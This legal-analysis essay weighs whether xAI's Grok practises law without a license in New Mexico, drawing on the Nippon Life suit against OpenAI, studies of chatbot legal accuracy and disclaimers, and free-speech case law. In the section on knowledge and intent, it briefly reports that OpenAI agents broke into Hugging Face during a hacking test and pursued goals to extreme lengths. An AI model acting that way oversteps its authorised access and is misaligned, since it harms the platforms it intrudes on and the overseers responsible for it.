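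The idea that a company can practice law isn't new. According to Kalish, companies began competing with lawyers for office work in the late nineteenth century, and in 1917 Illinois banned corporations from providing legal services to customers. Kalish considers that statute the obvious one to use against OpenAI, but Nippon Life didn't plead it. The insurer relied on the older Attorney Act, which the legislature wrote for individuals, and OpenAI can argue that Illinois wouldn't have needed the 1917 statute if the Attorney Act already covered companies. Torrez doesn't have this problem, because the defendants in both *Norvell* and *Guardian Abstract* were companies.

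In those two cases, though, employees did the work. xAI can object that practicing law involves judging someone's situation, and that nobody at the company has judged the tenant's. Sparks came close to answering this in 2024, when he wrote of medical images that the company that controls Grok also controls whatever judgment it has. Another answer comes from the purpose of the rule. A tenant who gives up a good $900 claim on bad advice loses the money whether or not an employee thought about the carpet first. If the objection succeeded, a title company could replace its clerks with a chatbot and lawfully sell the advice that Easley forbade the clerks to give.

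xAI might say instead that it never set out to offer legal help. A maker of word processors isn't practicing law when a customer types a will, and Grok is a general product too. The difference is that the word processor's customer supplies the words. New Mexico's test is also unusually unhelpful to this defense, since Easley was describing people who do legal work regularly as a sideline to some other business. Guardian Abstract sold title insurance.

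The argument applies only to the company that runs the service, which may not be the company that made the model. If the tenant downloads a published model and runs it on her own laptop, the developer never receives her question and produces nothing for her, so it much more closely resembles the publisher of a self-help book. If a start-up pays xAI for access to its models and sells tenants a deposit adviser under its own name, the start-up is the better defendant because it chose the legal purpose and found the customers.

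In Stanford Law School's *Designed to Cross*, Eran Kahana, a lawyer specializing in AI, argues that the line between legal information and unauthorized practice depends on what a company builds its system to do and to refuse, not on accuracy or disclaimers. Kahana says that OpenAI built nothing into ChatGPT to make it refuse at that line. This gives a court some human decisions to examine, such as the decision to let the chatbot answer Dela Torre at all. But the argument fits better with a product liability case, which is what Kahana calls this one in the title. Manufacturers can be liable for harm their products cause, so OpenAI could be liable for harm that ChatGPT caused without having practiced law itself. Nippon Life blurs this distinction when it replies, in a passage Kalish quotes, that under product liability law OpenAI "is responsible for that tool".

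A New Mexico court would probably accept that xAI is the one giving Grok's advice, at least on the website and app xAI runs. The court would have to go further than *Guardian Abstract*, but otherwise any company could avoid the licensing rule by automating its advice.

### What the company has to know

Much of the argument in the Chicago case is about whether OpenAI knew of the settlement and meant to have it broken, which Nippon Life must show to prove interference with the contract. Nippon Life argues in its complaint that OpenAI knew of the settlement because Dela Torre told ChatGPT about it. It also alleges that OpenAI monitors conversations and designed ChatGPT to keep people chatting.

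OpenAI replies that ChatGPT can't have the required knowledge or intent. Nippon Life has answered with a paper by Stanford scholars, who found that AI agents persist, adapt and strategize in ways that the law associates with intention. OpenAI responds that persistence isn't enough, and that the question is whether the AI "desired" the outcome. Nippon Life has also cited OpenAI's own description of its agents, which doesn't seem to fit a program that only predicts words. After the agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face in July 2026, OpenAI described them as "hyperfocused" on a goal and willing to go to extreme lengths for it.

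The episode damages OpenAI's rhetoric more than its legal case. The fact that agents pursued a goal during a hacking test doesn't show that ChatGPT wanted Dela Torre to break a contract, let alone that anyone at OpenAI did. The law often treats employers as knowing what their employees learn at work, but applying that rule to software would be new, and without limits it would treat OpenAI as knowing every secret its users had typed.

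Neither Easley's test nor the penalty in section 36-2-28.2 requires Torrez to prove that the adviser knew the advice was illegal or intended any harm. OpenAI's argument about intent is therefore of little use to xAI against New Mexico's licensing claim, though xAI can still use OpenAI's argument that nobody performed a legal service.

### What Musk and xAI have told users

Holding oneself out as a lawyer is easier to attribute to a chatbot's maker, because people wrote the words. The state would still have to show that those words amounted to a claim to a lawyer's status, or at least to a lawyer's knowledge.

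In October 2024, Musk invited people to submit their medical scans to Grok. The full post, which Sparks quotes, was more tentative than its best-known phrase suggests. Musk called the feature "early stage" and asked users to say where Grok "gets it right or needs work". Because doctors don't usually ask patients to assess a diagnosis, a reader could take the post as a call for testers. When someone asked about blood tests, Musk said Grok could analyze those as well.

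A company that invites people to use a tool often isn't claiming a professional's status. Blood-pressure monitors let customers do something that nurses do, and nobody thinks the company selling them is posing as a nurse. But a monitor shows a number and leaves someone else to interpret it. To "analyze" an X-ray or a lease is to say what it means for the person who sent it in, which is what people pay a professional to do. Musk's post therefore claims that Grok has an ability doctors have, though not that it is a doctor. The state could use that for the medical half of its claim. For the legal half, Musk's promise that Grok would later handle legal documents is very weak evidence, and Torrez will need something more recent.

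xAI tells users something different in its contracts, which it now issues under the name SpaceXSI. SpaceXSI's *Terms of Service* (2026), updated on 27 October, describe Grok's output as "not professional advice" and make users responsible for checking it. That is close to the opposite of holding out. However, these terms don't govern Grok on X, where Musk posted his invitation and where people accept X's terms instead. New Mexico hasn't agreed to either contract, so neither can decide whether xAI is practicing law.

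The terms also treat the user as the author of Grok's answers. Users own what Grok writes for them, and SpaceXSI says it is "not responsible" for it. Yet SpaceXSI's *Acceptable Use Policy* (2026) forbids customers to offer services that appear to be their own "when they are in fact from SpaceXSI". Torrez could cite both clauses to argue that SpaceXSI takes credit for the service while leaving users responsible for its answers.

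In the same policy, the company warns that it "is not a broker-dealer or a registered investment adviser" and that customers may not use Grok to give or receive investment advice unlawfully. The policy has no similar warning about lawyers or doctors. Leaving it out isn't a claim to be a law firm, but the investment warning shows that the company had thought about licensed professions and knew how to write such a disclaimer. The closest rule bars "high-stakes automated decisions" that affect a person's legal rights, and a tenant doesn't break it by reading Grok's advice and then making up her own mind.

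OpenAI's *Usage policies* go further, prohibiting "tailored advice that requires a license, such as legal or medical advice", unless a licensed professional is appropriately involved. Nippon Life dates this rule to 29 October 2025, more than nine months after Dela Torre began using ChatGPT for her case, and treats the delay as evidence of complicity. Bloomberg Government's *ChatGPT Terms Act as Liability Shield for Doling Out Legal Advice* describes such rules as a way for AI companies to shift liability to users.

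The rule fits awkwardly with OpenAI's defense. It prohibits the "provision" of tailored advice, but a woman who asks about her own settlement isn't providing advice to anyone. OpenAI may mean only people who pass ChatGPT's advice on to others, in which case the rule doesn't cover Dela Torre. Otherwise the provider must be ChatGPT, which OpenAI says can't practice law. xAI could copy the rule, but that would do little against the state's claim if Grok kept answering legal questions.

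### An insurer's suit and a state's suit

Nippon Life was Dela Torre's opponent and is not suing on behalf of ChatGPT's users. One of the orders it wants would take away the legal help she has been using against it. Nippon Life even argues in its complaint that a layperson with her hand and elbow symptoms could not have filed so much without ChatGPT, although the insurer had stopped her benefits because it no longer considered her disabled. A judge may be reluctant to let one side of a lawsuit use a rule meant to protect clients to take away the other side's legal help. Torrez, by contrast, is suing for the people who might get bad advice, whether or not they want him to.

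The insurer also has more to prove than Torrez does. It must connect its $300,000 in costs to OpenAI's conduct and not just to Dela Torre's anger, which the complaint describes at length. Torrez can seek an injunction without showing that any Grok user lost a case or money.

Nippon Life, however, has the stronger facts. It can name the user, date the conversation, and show the judge 87 filings. Those filings are litigation papers, and rules against unlicensed practice have always been strictest in litigation. New Mexico's theory also covers answers that people read at home and may never act on, and the press has not yet reported any of those answers.

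The Chicago court's ruling on Illinois law won't bind a judge in Santa Fe, and its reasons will matter more than its result. If the court dismisses the suit because a person who uses a chatbot is acting only for herself, xAI will cite the ruling. A dismissal because the Attorney Act doesn't cover companies, or because an insurer isn't the right plaintiff, would hardly help xAI. If the court lets the licensing claim go forward, Torrez will be able to cite a ruling that a chatbot company could be practicing law, though not that one has.

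## How reliable chatbot legal answers are, and what warnings do

New Mexico alleges that Grok lacks the competence and reliability that legal work demands, and that it has largely stopped telling users it isn't a lawyer. Researchers have tested other chatbots on legal questions and counted Grok's medical warnings, but nobody seems to have published a good test of Grok on legal questions.

The licensing claim doesn't depend on the quality of the answers. Grok could need a license to correctly advise the tenant in Albuquerque on what to sue for, but not to give her the wrong deadline for the return of her deposit. An accuracy score therefore can't establish whether a chatbot practices law, and the quality of its legal advice has to be measured separately from how often it gives such advice.

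### Tests of current chatbots

The closest thing to a test of Grok's legal answers is a study of how chatbots handle news. According to Bloomberg Government's *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (2026), researchers at Forum AI asked ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude and Grok more than 3,100 questions. Nearly 36 percent of the answers about elections contained at least one factual error. That figure is a poor guide to how accurately Grok would answer the tenant's questions, because election news changes daily, unlike the law on deposits.

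The most direct comparison with lawyers is Vals AI's *VLAIR* (2025), which tested ChatGPT, three specialist legal products and lawyers on 200 questions about US law typical of private practice. An answer counted as accurate only if it was substantively correct and contained no errors. The AI products averaged 80 percent for accuracy and the lawyers 71 percent, according to Legal Cheek's *AI beats lawyers at legal research, study finds* (2025). ChatGPT was nearly as good as the specialist products. The lawyers did better on four of the ten types of question, particularly those that needed context, judgment or a comparison of several jurisdictions.

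xAI could make a lot of a general chatbot beating lawyers at legal research. The answers are also old, since Vals AI collected them in July 2025, and newer models would probably score higher. But Practice Source's *Vals Legal AI Research Report Published.. ‘The Big Players Didn’t Play’* points out that the test used single questions with no follow-ups. A lawyer who writes a research question has already worked out what the problem is and which facts matter. The tenant hasn't.

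*Auditing Chatbots for Incursion into Professional Legal Practice* (Escher, Elliott and colleagues, 2026) tested situations closer to hers. The researchers collected 65 court rulings on unlicensed practice in immigration, bankruptcy, personal injury, foreclosure and family law, and rewrote the facts of each as a first-person story. In one, a couple behind on their mortgage ask which documents to file in court, then for help writing them, and then for legal authorities to cite. The researchers held these conversations with 23 chatbots released between 2023 and 2026, not including Grok. An AI model then judged whether each of the 26,910 replies amounted to legal advice.

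It labeled 58.4 percent of them as advice. The rate for individual chatbots ranged from 20.3 percent for one of Meta's models to 88.5 percent for one of DeepSeek's, and newer chatbots gave advice significantly more often than older ones. Company policy may partly explain this. Anthropic's published principles for its chatbot Claude favored replies that gave the least impression of specific legal advice until the company dropped that preference in January 2026. Claude Fable 5, released in June, had a rate 35.6 percentage points higher than Claude Haiku 4.5, released the previous October. However, Fable 5 was Anthropic's top paid model and Haiku 4.5 its free one, so the gap may partly reflect a difference in ability.

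Ordinary users would probably get advice at a rate other than 58.4 percent, because the researchers wrote their prompts to request the kind of help that courts had forbidden. The scoring is also strict. In the mortgage case, naming a single authority for the couple to cite counts as advice. The AI judge was only moderately reliable. On a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, its agreement with each of two human labelers was about 0.6, while the labelers' agreement with each other was 0.78.

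Escher and colleagues asked four attorneys to review ten chatbot conversations each. The attorneys found much of the advice incomplete or misleading, and some of it dangerous. When homeowners asked how to stop a sheriff's sale, several chatbots suggested filing for bankruptcy, which would halt it. The foreclosure attorney thought the first question was whether the owners could afford to keep the house, since they might do better to sell it themselves. One chatbot recommended that an injured person threaten to report an insurer to regulators, which an attorney warned might count as extortion.

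These reviews describe the faults well but don't measure how common they are. Forty conversations from a mixture of old and new models can't give an error rate for any one chatbot. The attorneys also had no lawyers' answers to compare with the chatbots' answers, and they were judging a product that competes with them.

### How the answers go wrong

The best-known error is inventing legal authorities. A database kept by Damien Charlotin, which Escher and colleagues cite, listed 2,199 court cases involving AI hallucinations by mid-October 2026. Giving the software a library of real documents reduces the problem but doesn't eliminate it. The Stanford study *Hallucination-Free?* (2024) examined research tools built that way and found that they misstated or miscited the law 17 to 33 percent of the time. One tool, asked about suing the federal government over its officers' misconduct, said that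 the officers must have been searching, seizing evidence or making an arrest at the time. The page it cited contradicts this. Those tools are more than two years old, so the percentages are a poor guide to today's chatbots, but the example still shows that an answer can cite a real source and misstate the law.

A citation can be real even when the rule it cites doesn't apply to the case, so a layperson who confirms only that the citation exists hasn't checked the answer, though she may reasonably think she has. *Legal LLM Hallucination Should Be Evaluated as Failure of Legal Warrant* (2026) explains this using a federal rule on appeals. Someone who loses a federal civil case normally has thirty days to appeal, but a separate provision allows sixty when the federal government is a party. An answer that quotes either provision perfectly can still give the wrong deadline if it overlooks who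 the parties are.

State law creates the same problem on a larger scale. Escher and colleagues print a reply from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 to someone who had shouted "I resign" at a manager and wanted to know whether that counted. The person hadn't said where they lived, and the reply began by assuming California. The user could see that assumption and correct it, but a New Mexico tenant who gets another state's deposit deadline, without being told it comes from another state, has no way to tell from the reply that it is wrong.

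A chatbot can also miss a state rule that the user never mentions. A review on Jotwell, a site where law professors discuss recent scholarship, describes tests in which several AI products analyzed statutes. Only one, a specialist legal tool, mentioned an important state rule that wasn't in the facts it was given. The general chatbots tested were probably old ones.

Chatbots can also give outdated legal answers, because a model that doesn't look anything up relies on what it learned in training. *Can an LLM tell me if I can legally get an abortion?*, by Encarnación and Metaxa, covers a subject where this matters a great deal. State abortion laws have diverged and kept changing since the Supreme Court's 2022 *Dobbs* decision, so an answer that was right when the model was trained could now send someone to the wrong state. Landlord-tenant law usually changes more slowly, but a tenant may not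 know whether hers has changed recently.

Missing facts are probably the hardest error to fix, because the user is the one who leaves them out. *LexPilot* (2026) reports an experiment in which eight law students and eight other undergraduates read about real Chinese civil cases for two minutes each, then wrote from memory to a legal assistant as if they were the plaintiff. The law students included 86.6 percent of the details that experts considered important to the dispute. The other students included 68.1 percent, in messages that were almost as long. The study is tiny, and people remember their own disputes better than a stranger's. But the tenant could remember everything about her apartment and still not know that the carpet's age matters.

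A lawyer would ask a client for missing details. The attorneys who worked with Escher and colleagues complained in every field that the chatbots didn't ask enough questions. After a car accident, for example, people tend to mention broken bones, but the chatbots didn't ask about neurological injuries. In immigration cases, some chatbots did ask questions, including whether the user had ever been deported. A lawyer has to keep that answer confidential, but a chatbot's maker has no such professional duty.

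### Lawyers and unaided laypeople

On the Vals AI questions, lawyers fell short of full accuracy 29 percent of the time, so the state can't treat a lawyer's answer as a perfect standard. It doesn't follow that 29 percent of clients get bad advice, because the scoring was strict and lawyers can normally ask questions and correct themselves.

There seems to be no comparable score for laypeople working alone. The nearest figure comes from *To Rely or Not to Rely?* (Bo, Wan and Anderson, 2024), in which 400 people answered difficult logic questions from the law school admission test. Without help, they got 36 percent right, compared with the 20 percent expected from guessing. But the questions require no knowledge of law, so the scores can't show how well a tenant would do with a statute and a search engine.

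That gap in the research is a problem for both sides, because without such a score nobody can say whether people do worse with a chatbot than without one, which is roughly the comparison Michals called for. Escher and colleagues cite evidence that people who draft court papers with AI get worse results. The software may be at fault, or chatbots may encourage people to pursue cases they were always going to lose, as Dela Torre did after signing away her claims. A fair test would give similar people with similar disputes a chatbot, a lawyer, or neither, and compare their results.

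### Fewer warnings

The state's allegation about disclaimers has better support, though the best data come from medicine. In *A Systematic Analysis of Declining Medical Safety Messaging in Generative AI Models*, Sharma, Alaa and Daneshjou (2025) tested models from five companies, including three versions of Grok, on 500 medical questions taken from common internet searches. They asked each question three times and counted the replies with a disclaimer that the model wasn't a medical professional or wasn't qualified to give medical advice.

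| Models from | Average share of replies with a disclaimer | Grok |
|---|---:|---|
| 2022 | 26.3% | No version tested |
| 2023 | 12.4% | Grok Beta: 6% |
| 2024 | 7.5% | Grok 2: no separate figure |
| 2025 | 0.97% | Grok 3: 0% |

The 2022 figure is shaky because the researchers tested only one model from that year. But the later figures fall steadily, and by 2025 none of the four models they tested gave a disclaimer in more than about 2 percent of its answers.

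Sharma and colleagues also submitted 1,500 mammograms, chest X-rays and photographs of skin. They report that the share of answers with disclaimers fell from 19.6 percent in 2023 to 1.05 percent in 2025. The second number looks wrong, because their own figures for the four 2025 models average about 10 percent, almost entirely because of Google's Gemini. The drop for Grok is clear enough, though, since Grok Beta added a disclaimer to 22.2 percent of its answers about mammograms and X-rays, and Grok 3 added none to any kind of image. The researchers ran these tests in early 2025, a few months after Musk invited the public to send Grok their scans.

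xAI has two reasonable replies. Sharma and colleagues didn't count advice to see a doctor as a disclaimer, so a reply could urge the user to get a professional opinion and still score zero. They also reached the models through the interface that software developers use, and the Grok app may show warnings that this interface leaves out. Grok 3 is old by now as well, and the state will need evidence about the versions New Mexicans use today.

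Nobody seems to have counted legal disclaimers in the same way. Escher and colleagues counted how often the chatbot suggested a lawyer or a legal aid organization. It did so in 81 percent of replies, or 61.5 percent excluding weak suggestions such as "you may want to consult an attorney". These numbers aren't comparable with Sharma's, because Sharma excluded the kind of sentence Escher counted.

Escher and colleagues say that newer chatbots refer people to lawyers less often, but that trend was not statistically significant by the usual threshold (p = 0.077). They have much stronger evidence that referrals decline within a conversation. Of the 23 chatbots, 22 referred people to lawyers less often in their second reply than in their first, typically by about 13 percentage points. Grok might therefore mention lawyers when the tenant asks whether her landlord may keep the $900, but be less likely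 to mention them while drafting her court papers, when she needs a lawyer more.

### Whether warnings change what people do

People seem quite willing to trust chatbots with legal questions. New Law Journal's *JUSTICE research finds AI chatbot chaos* (2026) reports that one in six people in Britain with a recent legal dispute had used a chatbot to discuss it or to draft a complaint. In experiments reported in *Objection Overruled!* (2024), laypeople who didn't know who had written the legal advice they read were more willing to act on ChatGPT's than on the lawyers'. The researchers add in Stuff that when they revealed the source, people were equally willing to follow either.

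The lawyers were at some disadvantage because they don't normally answer a legal problem in one paragraph. Participants also only said what they would do. But they knew the advice came from a chatbot and still trusted it as much as a lawyer's, which suggests that the words "I am not a lawyer" may not make people cautious.

Bo and colleagues ran the best experiment on disclaimers. Participants answered a question, saw advice from ChatGPT, and answered again. The researchers deliberately made half of the advice on the logic questions wrong. Some participants also saw a sentence reminding them to verify the information and adapt it to their own problem, because the chatbot might not know their full situation.

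On the logic questions, the reminder helped people reject wrong advice. When their answer differed from that advice, they stuck with their own answer 56 percent of the time with the reminder and 44 percent without it. The reminder didn't make them more reluctant to accept good advice. The improvement was modest, and their final scores weren't significantly better than those of people who saw no reminder.

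When people estimated the number of beans in a jar, the reminder made them rely less on the advice, but they got no better at telling good advice from bad. This may be because people can reread a logic question and find the flaw in an argument, but have little to check in a photograph of a jar. Legal questions are probably more like the jar. The tenant can't work out New Mexico's rule on carpets by thinking harder about Grok's answer, so a reminder to verify it helps only if she looks up the rule.

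Other studies are weaker and give little reason for optimism:

- Denecke and Gabarron (2026), in *But it sounded confident*, showed 115 people fifteen invented medical chats. Between 50 and 89 percent said they'd seek a second opinion when a chat included a disclaimer, and between 41 and 88 percent when it didn't. The chats also differed in the advice they gave, so the disclaimers' own effect is impossible to isolate.
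- Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, compared small, bold and top-of-page disclaimers with none, using 52 participants, and found no significant difference in how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. The measure is doubtful, since people who saw no disclaimer reported nearly as much influence as everyone else. One participant found that a disclaimer made the AI seem aware of its limits and therefore more trustworthy.
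- *Interacting with fallible AI* reports four experiments that went further and told people to distrust the AI and check every piece of advice. Their performance improved in only one of the four.

*Hallucinations in Organization-backed AI advisors* (2026), a review of this research, describes a study that may explain the pattern. In that study, warning people about AI as a source lowered their general trust in it, but the false information they had read from it influenced their reasoning as much as before.

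None of these experiments tested a warning on legal advice, and most used a general caution. A more specific warning, such as "This answer assumes that you live in California" or "I haven't seen your lease", might work better because it gives the user something to check.

### Proving deception

Leaving out "I am not a lawyer" is a weak example of a misleading omission under the Unfair Practices Act, because users already know that Grok is software. They are much less likely to know how often Grok gets questions like theirs wrong, or that its answer may be based on another state's law. If xAI knew these things and didn't tell users, the state would have a stronger claim.

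The state would need an error rate for Grok, which the studies of other companies' chatbots can't provide. It could demand xAI's internal test results during the lawsuit and have New Mexico lawyers grade a sample of real conversations. Proof that xAI had never tested Grok on legal questions would also help, though in its case against DoNotPay, the FTC could also point to that company's advertising.

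xAI may argue that dropping disclaimers misled nobody, since disclaimers hardly change what people do. The experiments give that argument some support. It would sit badly with the company's own terms of service, though, which rely on a disclaimer too. If people disregard a warning printed next to an answer, they are even less likely to act on one in a contract they agreed to months earlier.

### Proving unlicensed practice

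For the licensing claim, the state has to prove what kind of help Grok gives, and the accuracy of its answers matters only indirectly. A judge who weighed harm to the public, as Easley did in *Guardian Abstract*, would want to hear about the attorneys' criticisms and the 80 percent figure for ChatGPT.

The state could use Escher and colleagues' method almost immediately by running the same 65 conversations through Grok. A high score would show that Grok does work for which courts have penalized people. It wouldn't settle the matter in New Mexico, because the scoring doesn't measure whether a question is too difficult for an experienced layman, as Easley's test requires. xAI would also object that researchers had written the prompts to get forbidden answers. If lawyers sorted real conversations from New Mexico under the state's own test, the evidence would take longer to produce but would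 be much harder to dismiss.

Improving Grok's answers could also make its licensing problem worse. The attorneys' most consistent complaint was that chatbots don't ask for enough facts. But Easley forbade the title company's employees to gather a customer's facts in order to advise on them. If xAI trained Grok to ask how old the carpet was and what the lease said about it, the tenant would get a better answer, but the state could more easily call that answer the practice of law.

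## Whether free-speech law or federal law protects the answers

Suppose New Mexico proves that Grok gives the kind of advice that *Guardian Abstract* reserves for lawyers, and that xAI is the one giving it. xAI can still argue that the First Amendment, the constitutional guarantee of free speech, prevents the state from stopping it. It can also look for a federal statute that overrides New Mexico's licensing rules. The free-speech argument is the better of the two:

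1. Telling someone what her legal rights are is speech.
2. Requiring a license for it restricts that speech.
3. A restriction of that kind is unconstitutional unless it passes a demanding test.
4. A ban on Grok's legal advice fails the test.
5. So New Mexico can't ban Grok's legal advice.

Upsolve, a New York nonprofit, has made almost the same argument on behalf of human volunteers and has mostly lost so far. The argument also depends on Grok's answers being somebody's speech, and in 2025 a federal judge declined to assume that about another chatbot's answers.

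### Speech or conduct

States license professionals because of what they do for clients, and a state can describe a lawyer's advice as part of a service, like a surgeon's instructions during an operation, even though the advice consists of words. A law about conduct can incidentally restrict some speech without raising a serious free-speech problem.

The US Supreme Court rejected a version of this reply in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010). Federal law makes it a crime to give "material support" to foreign terrorist organizations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach two such groups peaceful skills, such as using international law to settle disputes. The government said the statute regulated conduct, but the Court disagreed, because the plaintiffs only wanted to talk, and whether they could do so legally depended on what they said. Under the statute, they could share general knowledge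 but not advice drawn from specialized knowledge, which is close to the distinction between legal information and legal advice.

The Court applied a demanding test but still upheld the ban because of the danger of helping terrorists. *Holder* therefore supports xAI's claim that legal advice is speech, but it also shows that a government can restrict such speech if its reasons are strong enough.

### NIFLA and Chiles

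Some appeals courts used to give "professional speech", meaning what licensed professionals say to clients in their work, less protection than other speech. The US Supreme Court refused to do so in *NIFLA v. Becerra* (2018). California had required licensed clinics that opposed abortion to post a notice telling women that the state offered free or low-cost abortions. The Court ruled against California and said that a state can't reduce people's speech rights just by requiring a license. It kept two exceptions, which let a state require businesses to disclose plain facts about their services and regulate professional conduct in ways that affect speech only incidentally.

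The latest decision is the U.S. Supreme Court's *Chiles v. Salazar* (2026). Kaley Chiles, a licensed counselor in Colorado, treats clients only by talking with them. Colorado barred counselors from trying to change a minor's sexual orientation or gender identity, but let them support a minor who was exploring an identity or changing gender. The state argued that it was regulating treatment.

On 31 March 2026, Chiles won by eight votes to one. Justice Gorsuch wrote that speech doesn't become conduct just because a state calls it treatment. Colorado's law let Chiles express one view but not the opposite one, so it discriminated by viewpoint, which the First Amendment almost never allows. The Court sent the case back because the lower courts had applied too weak a test.

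NetChoice, a technology industry group, says *Chiles* also stops states from treating limits on AI recommendations as mere regulation of business. That reading is reasonable, and Torrez would now struggle to argue that Grok's advice isn't speech at all. But the rest of *Chiles* helps xAI less. New Mexico's rule applies whether Grok sides with the tenant or her landlord. Gorsuch also observed that licensing laws have traditionally dealt with qualifications, as New Mexico's rule does. Colorado's law wasn't about qualifications, since the state conceded that an unlicensed life coach could lawfully give the advice it forbade Chiles to give.

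Justice Kagan, joined by Justice Sotomayor, added that a law restricting speech by topic, without favoring a viewpoint, would raise "a different and more difficult question". She suggested that the strictest test might not apply to such laws in doctors' and counselors' offices. Justice Jackson, who dissented, would give states even more leeway to regulate. So at least three justices might accept a less strict test for the medical half of New Mexico's claim, and the same reasoning could extend to lawyers.

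### Upsolve's volunteers

Debt collectors file about a quarter of lawsuits in New York's state courts. In 70 to 90 percent of these cases, the person they sue never responds, so the collector wins without proving anything, even if the debt doesn't exist. New York offers a one-page form on which people can answer by ticking boxes. But one of the boxes is for "laches", and few people know this means roughly that the creditor waited unfairly long to sue.

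Upsolve wanted to train volunteers to ask people some simple questions, then tell them whether to answer the lawsuit, which boxes to tick and where to send the form. The volunteers wouldn't charge, draft court papers or appear in court, and they would promise to stick to a guide that outside experts had reviewed. One of them was to be John Udo-Okon, a pastor in the South Bronx whose neighbors often asked him for this kind of help. Everyone agreed that the volunteers would be practicing law under New York's rules, so the only dispute was over the Constitution.

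In 2022, Judge Paul Crotty temporarily barred New York from enforcing its rules against the program. He concluded that the rules restricted speech because of its content, which triggers strict scrutiny. Under that test, the state must show that a restriction is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. Crotty thought New York would probably fail, since it could, for example, have required some training rather than a full law license.

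New York appealed. In the Second Circuit's *Upsolve, Inc. v. James* (2025), Judge Richard Sullivan agreed with Crotty that the volunteers' advice was speech. The state had argued that it regulated only the work of applying legal knowledge to a client's case, which a volunteer does before saying anything. Sullivan replied that the rules applied only once a volunteer gave someone the advice, since New York presumably wouldn't pursue a volunteer who worked out the right advice and kept it to himself.

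But Sullivan disagreed with Crotty about which test applied. He considered the rules content-neutral because they treat advice to creditors and debtors alike and leave everyone free to discuss the law in public or publish guides to it. They cover only speech with "a particular purpose, focus, and circumstance", a phrase from an earlier decision about licensing mental-health counselors. So New York only had to pass intermediate scrutiny, which requires that a restriction advance an important interest unrelated to suppressing speech and not burden substantially more speech than necessary. The court canceled Crotty's order and sent the case back.

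The case went to a different trial judge, Lewis Kaplan, who dismissed it on 6 March without requiring any evidence from the state (Kaplan, 2026, *Memorandum Opinion Granting Motion to Dismiss and Order*). The Volokh Conspiracy's *Court Upholds New York's Limits on Unauthorized Practice of Law* (2026) reprints much of his reasoning. Kaplan thought bad advice was especially dangerous to people already facing a lawsuit. It didn't matter that Upsolve's volunteers might be careful, because the test considers everyone who might give such advice in similar circumstances. New York also left plenty of speech unrestricted. Upsolve could post its whole training guide online, including the advice on when to tick each box. Lighter training requirements might work too, but under intermediate scrutiny the state doesn't have to choose the least restrictive option.

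Upsolve had meanwhile asked the US Supreme Court to review the 2025 decision. The Manhattan Institute (2026), a conservative think tank, told the justices that the case probably depended on the same issue as *Chiles*. According to Bloomberg Law's *Supreme Court Declines to Hear Debt Group's Free Speech Suit* (2026), the Court turned Upsolve down on 30 March, one day before it decided *Chiles*. The justices often hold a case when they think a coming decision may affect it, then send it back to the lower court afterward. They didn't do that here, which is a small sign that they saw a difference between the two cases. But they gave no reasons, and refusing to hear a case doesn't endorse the lower court's decision.

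Upsolve has appealed Kaplan's dismissal to the Second Circuit, which does not appear to have ruled yet. The Manhattan Institute's *Amicus Brief* for that appeal mainly addresses whether New York must produce evidence that advice like Upsolve's harms anyone. Torrez would benefit if states do not need such evidence, because there is little evidence on whether people do worse with a chatbot than without one.

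### Which test New Mexico would face

The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, argues that the Second Circuit chose the wrong test, because whether a volunteer breaks the law depends on what he talks about. He may lawfully suggest ways to budget for a debt, but he commits a crime if he explains the debt's legal consequences.

Cato has the better argument on this point. Sullivan notes that New York treats creditors and debtors alike, which shows that its rules don't favor a viewpoint, but they can still single out a topic. *Holder* also treated a ban on advice drawn from specialized knowledge as a restriction on content. Sullivan replies that a rule can be neutral even if officials must look at what someone said, as long as they look only to see what the speech was for. That's true of some rules, but it's hard to identify legal advice without asking whether it is about the law.

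xAI might not get strict scrutiny even if a court classifies New Mexico's rule as content-based, because Kagan's opinion in *Chiles* gives judges a reason to relax the test when a state isn't trying to suppress ideas. New Mexico courts also don't have to follow the Second Circuit.

New Mexico could try to avoid a demanding test by showing that its rule belongs to a long tradition, as laws against fraud do. Colorado tried this in *Chiles* and failed, partly because no state seems to have licensed counselors until 1976. States have licensed lawyers for much longer. But Cato reports that no significant restrictions on legal practice remained by the Civil War, and that the American Bar Association didn't appoint its first committee on unauthorized practice until 1930. Illinois judges enforced a licensing act in 1841, but that case concerned a paper filed in court, and New Mexico's 1909 statute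 is also mostly about courts. The tradition is therefore much stronger for lawsuits than for informal advice.

A New Mexico judge would most likely apply intermediate scrutiny, because the only recent appeals court decision on unlicensed legal advice applied it and *Chiles* didn't clearly overrule that decision.

### Whether a ban on Grok's advice would pass

If New York may stop trained volunteers from explaining a one-page form for free, New Mexico can probably stop a company from advising people on whatever legal problem they type in. New Mexico's rule also burdens less speech than New York's in one respect, because *Guardian Abstract* allows laymen to answer easy legal questions.

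Torrez would lose that advantage if he insisted that Grok stop answering any legal questions. Kaplan upheld New York's rules largely because they did not restrict general discussion of the law. An order that barred Grok from telling the tenant how many days her landlord has to return a deposit would burden speech that poses little danger and would probably fail even intermediate scrutiny. An order limited to difficult advice on a user's own case would probably survive that scrutiny.

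xAI has one argument that Upsolve didn't have. Kaplan described New York's rules as a restriction and not a prohibition, because anyone may advise clients after getting a license. Grok can't get a license, and neither can xAI. The company probably couldn't fix this by hiring lawyers, since the New Mexico Supreme Court held in *Norvell* that a collection agency couldn't sell legal services through its own attorneys. For xAI, the license requirement is a complete ban.

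The state can answer that xAI's employees and everyone else remain free to qualify, and that companies have no special right to practice a profession. In 2019 the Fourth Circuit upheld a North Carolina rule that kept a trade association from selling its members legal advice through lawyers it employed. But that decision treated practicing law mainly as conduct rather than speech, a view that is harder to defend after *Chiles*. Kaplan's opinion doesn't answer xAI's argument well enough, and the argument could persuade a judge who already doubted that the ban protects anyone.

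The state could still lose under intermediate scrutiny. The Second Circuit mentions a 2025 decision in which the Seventh Circuit found that a licensing law failed that test. The case involved an Indiana woman who advised dying people and their families about funerals without a funeral director's license. If the judge in Santa Fe wanted evidence that Grok's advice does harm, the state would have to find that evidence.

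xAI could also argue that New Mexico's rule is too vague, since the state has never defined practicing law. People who can't tell what a rule forbids may keep quiet to be safe, which makes vagueness a bigger problem in rules about speech. The argument is strongest for questions of middling difficulty, such as how much the tenant owes for a burn on an eight-year-old carpet. It is much weaker for drafting a complaint, which *Norvell* clearly covers. The Second Circuit also left open whether drafting court papers is speech or conduct, so the state has a second way to defend that part of its claim.

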